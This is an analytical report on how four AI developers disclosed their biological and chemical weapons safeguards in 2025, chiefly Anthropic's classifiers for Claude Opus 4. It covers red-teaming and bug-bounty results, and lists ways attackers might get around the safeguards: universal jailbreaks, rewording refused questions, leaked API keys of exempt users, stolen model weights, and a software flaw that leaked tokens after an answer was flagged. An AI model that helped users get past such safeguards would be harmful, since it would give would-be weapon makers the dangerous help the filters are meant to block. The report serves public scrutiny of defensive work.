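# How Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed their biological and chemical misuse safeguards in 2025

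## Why safeguards became the main safety claim in 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI develop the AI models behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The scientific knowledge that lets such a model tutor a virology student could also help someone who wants to make a weapon. The weapons at issue are usually called CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a term that also covers the knowledge needed to make them. For some years developers could answer this worry by pointing out how little their models could contribute, but in 2025 they could no longer say this, at least about biology. Between May and August all four companies announced that their strongest models might give real help to someone making a biological weapon, but that safeguards made the models acceptable to release. The companies' published accounts of those safeguards ranged from long reports with test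 results to a few lines.

### Two arguments for releasing a model

A developer can argue that a model lacks the dangerous ability, so even a determined user would gain little from it without safeguards. Or it can accept that the model may have the ability and argue that safeguards stop people from using it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allows both arguments. The policy is a safety framework, a published document that sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) and the safeguards they trigger. Under version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, Anthropic may release a model whose abilities are far enough below the thresholds. It may also release one that has passed a threshold if the matching safeguards are in place and the model is still well below the next threshold.

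The ability in question is uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that repeats an encyclopedia entry on anthrax gives no uplift, but one that works out why a beginner's laboratory procedure keeps failing may give a lot, because such help used to require an experienced colleague.

Developers measure uplift without safeguards, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests can score badly on a weapons test by refusing to answer. They use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that attempts whatever the testers ask. Anthropic assumes that outsiders may bypass the safeguards or steal the model, so it requires tests without any safety mechanism that could hide an ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a version with a negligible rate of refusals and the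 best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities therefore weakens as scores rise, and it can also weaken over time even if the model doesn't change.

The argument from safeguards requires different evidence. The main safeguard in 2025 was the classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Users can sometimes get past it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets an answer the safeguards should have prevented, for example by rewording a question the model has refused. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field, than about those that yield a single answer, because making a weapon takes a long series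 of answers. To find such weaknesses, companies use red teaming, in which people try to make the model or its safeguards fail. For example, a company might pay outside specialists to attack a new classifier for several weeks before launch.

These safeguards don't help if somebody steals the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights to another machine can run the model without them, and can probably train away the refusals as well. A complete safety argument based on safeguards must therefore cover theft as well as misuse through the product.

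OpenAI's framework lists three claims a company might make about malicious users of its product: they cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or the people with access would not use the model to cause harm. A developer may combine these claims. The sufficiency claim is the statement, with reasons, that the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. At OpenAI, an internal committee assesses this claim and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

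Outsiders can check claims about a model's capabilities more easily than claims about its safeguards. Anyone can run a public biology test on a released model to get some idea of what it knows, though refusals make the results harder to interpret. But usually only the company knows how often a classifier misses harmful content, how quickly staff notice an attack and how many employees can access the weights. The public depends on what the developer chooses to disclose about these, usually in a system card or model card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards.

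### From inability to safeguards, May to August 2025

OpenAI announced its shift to relying on safeguards before making it. In the April 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy even without safeguards, because of the models' "own limitations". It expected this to end soon. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post published the same day, added that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place".

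Anthropic was the first of the four to release a model on the new basis. It had released all its earlier models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a baseline that includes training models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the last model before the change, Anthropic concluded that ASL-2 was still enough but warned that it might not be for much longer. On 22 May, it launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of deployment and security standards that it described as suitable against sophisticated attackers without state backing.

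In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach OpenAI's High capability threshold. Fortune (2025), reporting on the interview, wrote that the company called its concern "novice uplift". OpenAI first treated a release as High capability on 17 July, with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. In August it did the same with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5.

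Google DeepMind followed on 1 August. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an early alert for CBRN and that the company had added mitigations in response. xAI came last, with two documents dated 20 August. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's strong biological abilities as the reason for deploying filters. Its Risk Management Framework (2025) acknowledges that advanced models "without any safeguards" could lower the barrier to CBRN weapons. The framework has no capability threshold like those of the other three companies, and its release criterion is instead based on how often a model answers restricted questions.

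The change also did not extend to all CBRN risks. OpenAI's High threshold covers only biological and chemical threats, and the company uses biological tests as the indicator for both because, it says, biological weapons could do more damage. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to its list for further research. xAI still argued from inability for those risks, saying that its models had probably not trained on secret nuclear information and that the materials are tightly controlled. Google likewise reported that Deep Think had not reached its hacking thresholds. A single model card could therefore argue from inability for some risks and from safeguards for others.

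### Three thresholds that differ in who gets help

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a written threshold for this kind of help, and the three look similar at first sight. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The relevant one is CBRN Uplift Level 1, in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Compared with | What the help achieves |
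|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CBRN-3 | "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" | Online resources of 2023 | Significant assistance in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI: High | "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Meaningful assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
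| Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 | "a low-resourced actor" | No use of generative AI | Significant assistance with scientific protocols, and with it a substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event |

Anthropic describes the attacker's education, giving an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as an example. This attacker has no specialist expertise but does have funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI defines a "novice" as someone who already has some relevant technical background. A physics graduate clearly fits Anthropic's description but might not fit OpenAI's, because OpenAI doesn't explain what "relevant" means. OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify how much money or time the novice has.

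Google DeepMind's definition describes the actor's resources and doesn't specify their education. Taken literally, a low-resourced actor could be a trained biologist working alone on a small budget, while a rich group of beginners might not qualify. The definition also requires a mass casualty event, which is a higher threshold of harm than the other two set. It seems quite possible for a model to meet one company's threshold but not another's, so it is risky to treat the three companies' announcements as the same finding.

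The choice of baseline also matters, because a company that compared its new model with its rivals' current chatbots would find very little uplift, however capable the whole industry had become. Fixing the baseline at 2021 or 2023 avoids this problem. Anthropic gives this reason for its choice, but concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Both Anthropic and OpenAI still reserve the right, under stated conditions, to lower their requirements if another developer passes a threshold without comparable safeguards.

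Even with the exact wording, an outsider could not apply Anthropic's published definition to a model with much confidence. The summary in the main text of the policy refers to people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but the detailed definition in the appendix covers "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one, so help with any one of the three would be enough. Anthropic also wrote that it was uncertain where to draw the line, and that it kept a confidential list of specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections.

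### Thresholds not ruled out

None of the three companies announced that a model had crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if further testing put the model below the threshold. It applied the protections anyway because its policy requires it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below. The company had foreseen that this uncertainty might last, and that it might be unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold even when the model had not been shown to be close to it.

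OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and that it had chosen "a precautionary approach". Anthropic, by contrast, had said that it lacked proof of safety. The two statements are compatible, but OpenAI's is slightly less informative, because a company could say the same of a model it considered quite unlikely to be dangerous.

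Google DeepMind used an alert threshold, a test result set below a CCL, to warn that a model might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google wrote that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL.

Fortune (2025) missed these distinctions the day after ChatGPT agent launched. It explained the High classification as meaning that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which is the definition of the threshold but more than OpenAI had claimed about the product. Still, once a company treats a model as having passed the threshold, its own framework requires the full safeguards, even if it has not confirmed the ability. If the model does turn out to have the ability, those safeguards are the only barrier to a malicious user exploiting it.

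### What the companies had promised to publish

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had pledged to publish safety reports before 2025. They were among seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the US government in July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) does not list xAI among the seven. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments, which include publishing reports for all significant new public releases within their scope. These reports should contain the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as the companies can responsibly disclose them, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for release.

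Two features of the 2023 text became important in 2025. It sets no deadline, so a company that publishes a report weeks after a launch can say it kept the promise. It also applies only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. That covers every flagship model of 2025 if "current" means July 2023, but only a new overall leader if it means the time of release. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a model card, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model was almost certainly in scope.

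The second set of promises dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government counted 16 signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and this time xAI signed along with the other three. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each framework was to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments. Nolan and Kahn quote an exception for cases where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies were still to share the withheld details with their home governments. The exception is reasonable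 for weapons research, but it is also wide because each company decides for itself when it applies.

The companies also made promises in their own frameworks, some firmer than others. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model, and to commission an outside review of its procedures roughly once a year. OpenAI promised information about the safeguards of any model beyond High, with redactions where necessary. Google DeepMind committed to much less. It aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk", and may consider telling others. xAI listed things that it "may publish".

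### Releases and documents of 2025

The frameworks quoted here are the 2025 versions. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026), and by July the policy had reached version 3.4.

- February: OpenAI's Deep Research, with a system card some weeks after launch.
- 4 February: version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.
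- Late March: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card.
- 14 April: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without a system card.
- 15 April: version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.
- 16 April: Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), with a promise of separate reports on dangerous capabilities.
- 14 May: version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 22 May: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3, with a report on the new safeguards.
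- June: Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models.
- 9 July: xAI's Grok 4, without a safety report.
- July: the Summer 2025 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a watchdog that grades AI companies.
- 17 July: ChatGPT agent, with OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).
- 1 August: Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, with its model card.
- 7 August: OpenAI's GPT-5, with its system card.
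- 20 August: xAI's Grok 4 model card and Risk Management Framework, by the date printed on both.
- 17 November: xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).
- 18 November: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a model card and, the same month, a separate report under the Frontier Safety Framework.

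## Anthropic and Claude Opus 4: the safeguards described and the test results published

Anthropic published two reports on its new protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is an overview of both parts of ASL-3, the deployment measures and the security measures. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers only the deployment measures, but in more depth, and has nearly all the test results. It is a redacted version of the internal assessment that Anthropic's policy requires to determine whether the safeguards meet the standard.

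Both reports concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because Anthropic expects a beginner to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. At the launch, Anthropic said the new measures did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic planned to make universal jailbreaks harder to find, detect any that were found, and use them to repair the defences.

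### The classifiers

The main safeguard is a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, that run during the conversation. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers. Its safeguards research team had described how to build them four months earlier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

The work starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of content to block and to allow. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that could be legitimate but were also relevant to the threats it had in mind. An example constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are meant to stop the classifier from blocking too many harmless requests.

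Language models then turn the list into training data. A helpful-only model writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out any refusals. The team creates more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds a set of harmless questions. It then trains a language model on all this data to tell harmful content from harmless content. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

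Classifying answers is harder, because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. Sharma and colleagues trained their answer classifier to estimate, after every token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. For an answer with T tokens, let y be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let p(t) be the probability of harm that the classifier gives after the first t tokens. The main part of the training penalty is the sum, for t from 1 to T, of the cross-entropy between y and p(t), so the penalty is smaller if the classifier recognises a harmful answer early. During training, they gradually replaced p(t) with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system runs in practice, where an answer is stopped permanently once the estimate passes a set threshold.

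A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. The team's first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. An improved version, built for chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The classifiers that launched with Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that their false positives (harmless requests that the classifier blocks) had fallen "significantly" since the research phase, but gave no rate.

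### Detection, repair and exemptions

In addition to the live classifiers, Anthropic ran offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. These can be more accurate because they don't have to keep up with a live chat, but they run too late to block an answer. Anthropic hoped to learn which jailbreaks people were using and how often the live classifiers failed. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), however, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" the measure because the company had not found it actionable enough. Detection presumably now depends more on outsiders than the 2025 plan suggested.

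Some of those outsiders take part in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic (2025) offered researchers up to $25,000 through the bounty company HackerOne for each universal jailbreak of the unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That round ended on 18 May, and the participants moved on to Opus 4 on 22 May. Rewards under the ASL-3 plan ran from $1,500 to $26,000, with higher rewards for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and gave better answers. Anthropic calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours.

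By February 2026 Anthropic listed the maximum reward in its bug bounty program as $45,000 and reported an average of more than 100 active participants a month since the launch. The program's terms page, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, lists a maximum of $35,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed.

Anthropic also pays threat intelligence firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks that people are sharing or selling, and for leaked API keys, which give a customer's software access to a model. Keys from customers with exemptions are the most valuable because they may give access to a model without the classifiers.

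Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can usually adjust the classifiers, which it says "can often be done in 1-10 days". An attack that exposes a more basic flaw may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months. How fast Anthropic acts also depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how good the answers it produces are, and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

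To test the quick kind of repair, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming and divided them by date. It had a language model write variations on the attacks in the older half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could add days.

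Retraining also raised the false-positive rate on harmless biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5% on test sets such as the biology part of GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic expected that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would lower the rate. The fall in attack success probably somewhat overstates how well the method works, because both halves of the data came from the same red-teaming programme and the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones. In the overview, Anthropic acknowledged that retraining works less well against attacks unlike those in the training data.

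Some customers have good reasons to ask about the blocked subjects, and Anthropic exempts them from some of the classifiers after a manual check. Staff look at whether the organisation is legitimate, how it protects its information and whether it has kept to the usage policy, and the company continues to monitor exempted users. Since 19 November 2025 it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, instead of to the whole organisation. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions and a few hundred other users had them. The company also does not require the classifiers for Claude Gov, a version for people with US security clearances working on secret government networks.

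### How far human red teamers got

Anthropic used rubrics to score its two large tests with human red teamers. For each forbidden question, staff collected answers from a helpful-only model, and a language model listed details that recurred in them, such as a temperature or a type of protocol. Another model counted how many of these details appeared in the answer a red teamer extracted. In the earlier test, an answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the helpful-only answers. The method is quick and consistent, but it favors long answers and does not measure whether a beginner could act on them. Sharma and colleagues thought that many answers with fairly high scores were much less useful than those from an unguarded model.

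Anthropic ran the first of the two tests on its prototype. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would extract answers to ten CBRN questions. The best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which explains why Anthropic's summaries give the more cautious figure of "over 3,000".

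None of the 113 reports that participants submitted passed on all ten questions. When the team required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. One report at first looked like a complete success, but the team traced it to a fault in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked, but an attacker could still have exploited the fault. This prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is better evidence of what the method can do when refusal rates are ignored than of how a product would perform.

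The second test was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the challenge drew more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the mean was 50.

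Both accounts give the number of red teamers as 339, but this counts only those who got past the classifiers on the first question. The success rate of four in 339 therefore applies to people who had already beaten the system once. If anyone failed at the first question, the rate among everyone who tried was lower. According to the post, Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. The safeguards report does not make this distinction.

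The test conditions helped the red teamers. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The feedback seems to have mattered, since red teamers needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. Even those who had answered seven questions spent at least three more hours on the last. Still, 50 hours is not much for someone who spends weeks or months on a weapon, as Anthropic expects an attacker to do. The figure is more reassuring about people without these red teamers' skills.

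### Whether jailbroken answers were worse

Anthropic argued that even a successful jailbreak usually gives poorer answers than an unguarded, "helpful-only" model. On seven of the eight questions in the public challenge, the average score of the passing answers was 59% to 75% of the helpful-only model's. On the remaining question the passing answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4, so Anthropic's description of the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher" is not quite accurate.

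Anthropic gives another explanation for the gap, which is that participants moved on to the next question as soon as an answer passed, so they had no reason to look for a better one. On six of the eight questions, the average score was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. The scores therefore show how much detail participants needed to extract to win, but are only weak evidence of how much they could have extracted.

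An uplift trial in the appendix to the safeguards report gives more direct evidence. Anthropic recruited 24 people with a science or engineering background but no biology experience, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red teamer. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans.

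The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group showed no statistically significant difference from the group with only internet search, even though Anthropic had given it three days instead of two because of technical problems. With eight people in a group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the answers as much.

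Later measurements support the warning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two attacks of the kinds that had defeated earlier classifiers. Its accuracy was 74.2% without an attack, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They were concerned about the difference between the attacks because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

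### Tests of the classifiers for release

Anthropic said the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and had to meet a stricter limit on false positives, so they might be easier to defeat. It also noted that the challenge used chemistry questions, while the classifiers at launch covered biology, and that some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others. Anthropic expected red teamers to get better at attacking systems of this kind, which were still unusual.

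Anthropic published mainly automated results for the release candidate itself. In the tests below, a case generally counts as blocked if the classifiers stop the prompt or the answer.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for knowledge useful to weapon makers | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical knowledge in virology | 72.3% |
| Prompts and answers from an internal trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
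| 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak alterations to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from outside testing of an early version | 98.3% (previous system: 93.1%) |

The first two figures look poor but are difficult to interpret. Both question sets exclude the most dangerous material, so Anthropic neither expected nor wanted to block everything in them. Without a target figure, an outsider cannot tell whether the unblocked third of WMDP was harmless textbook knowledge or a gap in coverage. The internal trial, which produced the 100% result, was closer to the threat that concerned the company.

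The 99.7% figure comes from a broad set of alterations but only 25 questions, and Anthropic removed alterations too complex for a helpful-only model to handle. The average is also limited evidence about universal jailbreaks because it doesn't show how the 30 or so failures were distributed. Failures scattered at random would be of little use to an attacker, but if most came from one alteration, an attacker could use it repeatedly.

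In the last test, the share of attacks that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. However, people had devised those attacks against an early version and had no chance to adapt them to the new one. There is much less evidence from people who could adapt their attacks. Anthropic wrote that its bug bounty and other red teaming had found "several" methods that extracted relevant information, that this information was in most cases highly degraded, and that it had effective remedies for the weaknesses. It did not say how many people took part in this round or for how long.

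### What Anthropic has published since

Cunningham and colleagues later reported more extensive human testing of four successive designs. Their "last-generation" system had separate classifiers for prompts and answers and guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used in the bounty round just before Opus 4 launched. Its results may therefore be the closest published evidence on the classifiers Anthropic launched with, although the paper does not identify the system as the one used at launch. The table counts a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

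| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, a cheap classifier before a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

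Red teamers estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find the four complete jailbreaks of the last-generation system, compared with an average of 50 hours in the public challenge. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions and conditions differed, but they are consistent with Anthropic's warning that smaller classifiers might be weaker.

The newer designs evaluate an answer together with its prompt, which makes disguised content easier to recognise. The latest one starts with a probe, a simple calculation on internal values that the model already produces as it writes. The probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. In an estimated 1,736 hours, red teamers found one high-risk weakness in this system, after 30 hours of work. At the last-generation rate, the same number of attempts would have found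 three or four. The improvement is plausible, but the difference is too small to establish it alone. The zero for the earlier two-stage system also needs a qualification, because experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In a summary of this work, Anthropic put the extra computation at roughly 1% and reported that refusals of harmless queries fell 87% from the January 2025 figure of 0.38%. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the previous-generation system in the same paper.

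In May 2025, Anthropic described its classifiers as blocking only a narrow class of harmful information. When it later launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists, but it feared that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and blocking these queries allowed it to release the model for everything else.

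Anthropic also found that the classifiers had not covered all its traffic. It disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. The blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, which helps explain why the gap lasted eleven months.

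Anthropic searched the transcripts with a newer model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62 that did not, along with a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The red-teaming figures could not have revealed this problem, because they measure how well a classifier resists attack when it is switched on.

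By autumn 2026 Anthropic had also automated much of the work of attacking its classifiers. A 19 October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared an automated red-teaming system with the people in its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses sooner, but the hours reported in 2025 are now a poorer guide to the protection a classifier gives, because they measured people working largely by hand.

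## Anthropic and Claude Opus 4: the argument that the safeguards were enough

Anthropic used its test results to argue that the new safeguards met the deployment half of ASL-3. This is a narrower claim than saying that Claude Opus 4 was safe, because it only concerns whether the company had done what its own policy required. Anthropic spread the reasoning across its safeguards report, but it comes down to five premises:

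1. To make a CBRN weapon with a model's help, someone without specialist training needs detailed answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.
2. Such a person wants the kinds of weapon that the classifiers cover.
3. To get that much help, they need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers accurate and detailed, or some other way around the classifiers, such as stolen model weights.
4. Good universal jailbreaks are hard to find, Anthropic can quickly repair most of those it learns about, and the other ways around are unlikely to work.
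5. The policy requires significant obstacles on the likeliest paths to a weapon, not certainty on every path.

If all five premises are true, the safeguards meet the standard. Anthropic mostly tested how hard jailbreaks are to find and how quickly it can fix them. It based its description of the attacker on consultations with experts, and the last premise is its interpretation of its own rules.

### How Anthropic read its own standard

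Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret this phrase in more than one way. It took the phrase to require identifying the most likely ways AI could help people obtain and use CBRN weapons, and placing "significant obstacles" in those paths.

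Anthropic set no numerical target because it saw no sound way to choose one. There is no track record of people building such weapons with AI from which to calculate the risk. A target such as one successful misuse in a thousand attempts would have implied more precision than the evidence supported.

Anthropic also considered and rejected two stricter readings of the standard. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other to stop the likely ones every time. It argued that the policy calls for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be unnecessary if the defences could never fail, and that it describes good risk management as "proportional" and "iterative". Anthropic added that when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that the standard was meant to end this.

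It seems reasonable not to demand perfection, but some of the policy's detailed criteria fall between perfection and "significant obstacles". One requires red teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Needing a skilled person to spend 50 hours finding a jailbreak is certainly a significant obstacle, but it is much less clear whether this makes success highly unlikely for a determined group. Without a target, it is also hard to say what test result would have counted as a failure.

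The seven criteria cover threat modelling, layered defences, red teaming, rapid repair, monitoring, trusted users, and models that run on other companies' platforms. Anthropic kept the detailed evidence on threat modelling and other companies' platforms internal. The lack of published threat-modelling evidence matters more, because the rest of the argument depends on having identified the right threats.

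### What the argument assumes about attackers

Anthropic developed its profile of the attacker with the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and through a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic considered it "highly likely" that most of the risk comes from attackers who need prolonged help and want the weapons its classifiers cover.

Anthropic was less sure that attackers need prolonged help. Someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. The company was not confident about how likely this was, but it thought a person with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice, so it left short interactions out of its main analysis for the time being.

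The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disagrees. He accepts that sustained help probably adds more risk, but points out that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, in which case a single useful conversation could make a large difference.

Anthropic's own trials give some support to each side. In a test of Opus 4 without safeguards, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that they scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. The first score is 2.53 times the second, not far below the 2.8 times that the company used as its threshold for ASL-3. So two days with a model can improve a beginner's plan a great deal. But every participant still made critical errors, which suggests that a real attacker would have needed to come back for more help.

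The assumption about weapons is also questionable. The standard covers all CBRN weapons, but the classifiers at launch covered only biological ones. By February 2026, Anthropic had narrowed this part of its risk analysis to chemical and biological weapons, because a lack of materials holds back nuclear and radiological attackers more than a lack of knowledge does. It gave priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It argued that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. These are sensible reasons for focusing on biology, but they don't show that the 2025 safeguards were robust against chemical misuse.

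Anthropic admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little help or who take a different approach to CBRN weapons. It still expected the classifiers to reduce the risk from short interactions, because they are meant to block every harmful exchange, but it was less confident about this. It read the standard as not requiring strong assurance against either kind of attacker.

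### Seven ways around the safeguards

The safeguards report lists seven ways an attacker might still get substantial help, and the February 2026 risk report reassesses each of them.

| Route | Reason for reassurance, May 2025 | Assessment, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic can notice and repair them quickly | Rare, with no known cases since May 2025 |
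| Finding a universal jailbreak alone | The attacker must find it well before bounty hunters and everyone else | "Plausible", but testers find few, and most of those seem to give worse answers |
| Getting a secret jailbreak from someone else | Every other buyer must also keep it secret, and buying it risks detection | Unlikely |
| Gaining or stealing a trusted user's access | Anthropic vets and monitors these users and searches for leaked keys | Unlikely, "though not implausible" |
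| Stealing the model weights | Very hard for the "vast majority" of attackers | Very hard for "the majority" of attackers |
| Using a copy that someone else has stolen and spread | The thief must spread it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down | Unlikely |
| Asking questions that seem harmless | The classifiers aim to catch this | Unlikely |

The February list also has an eighth route, which Anthropic redacted in full.

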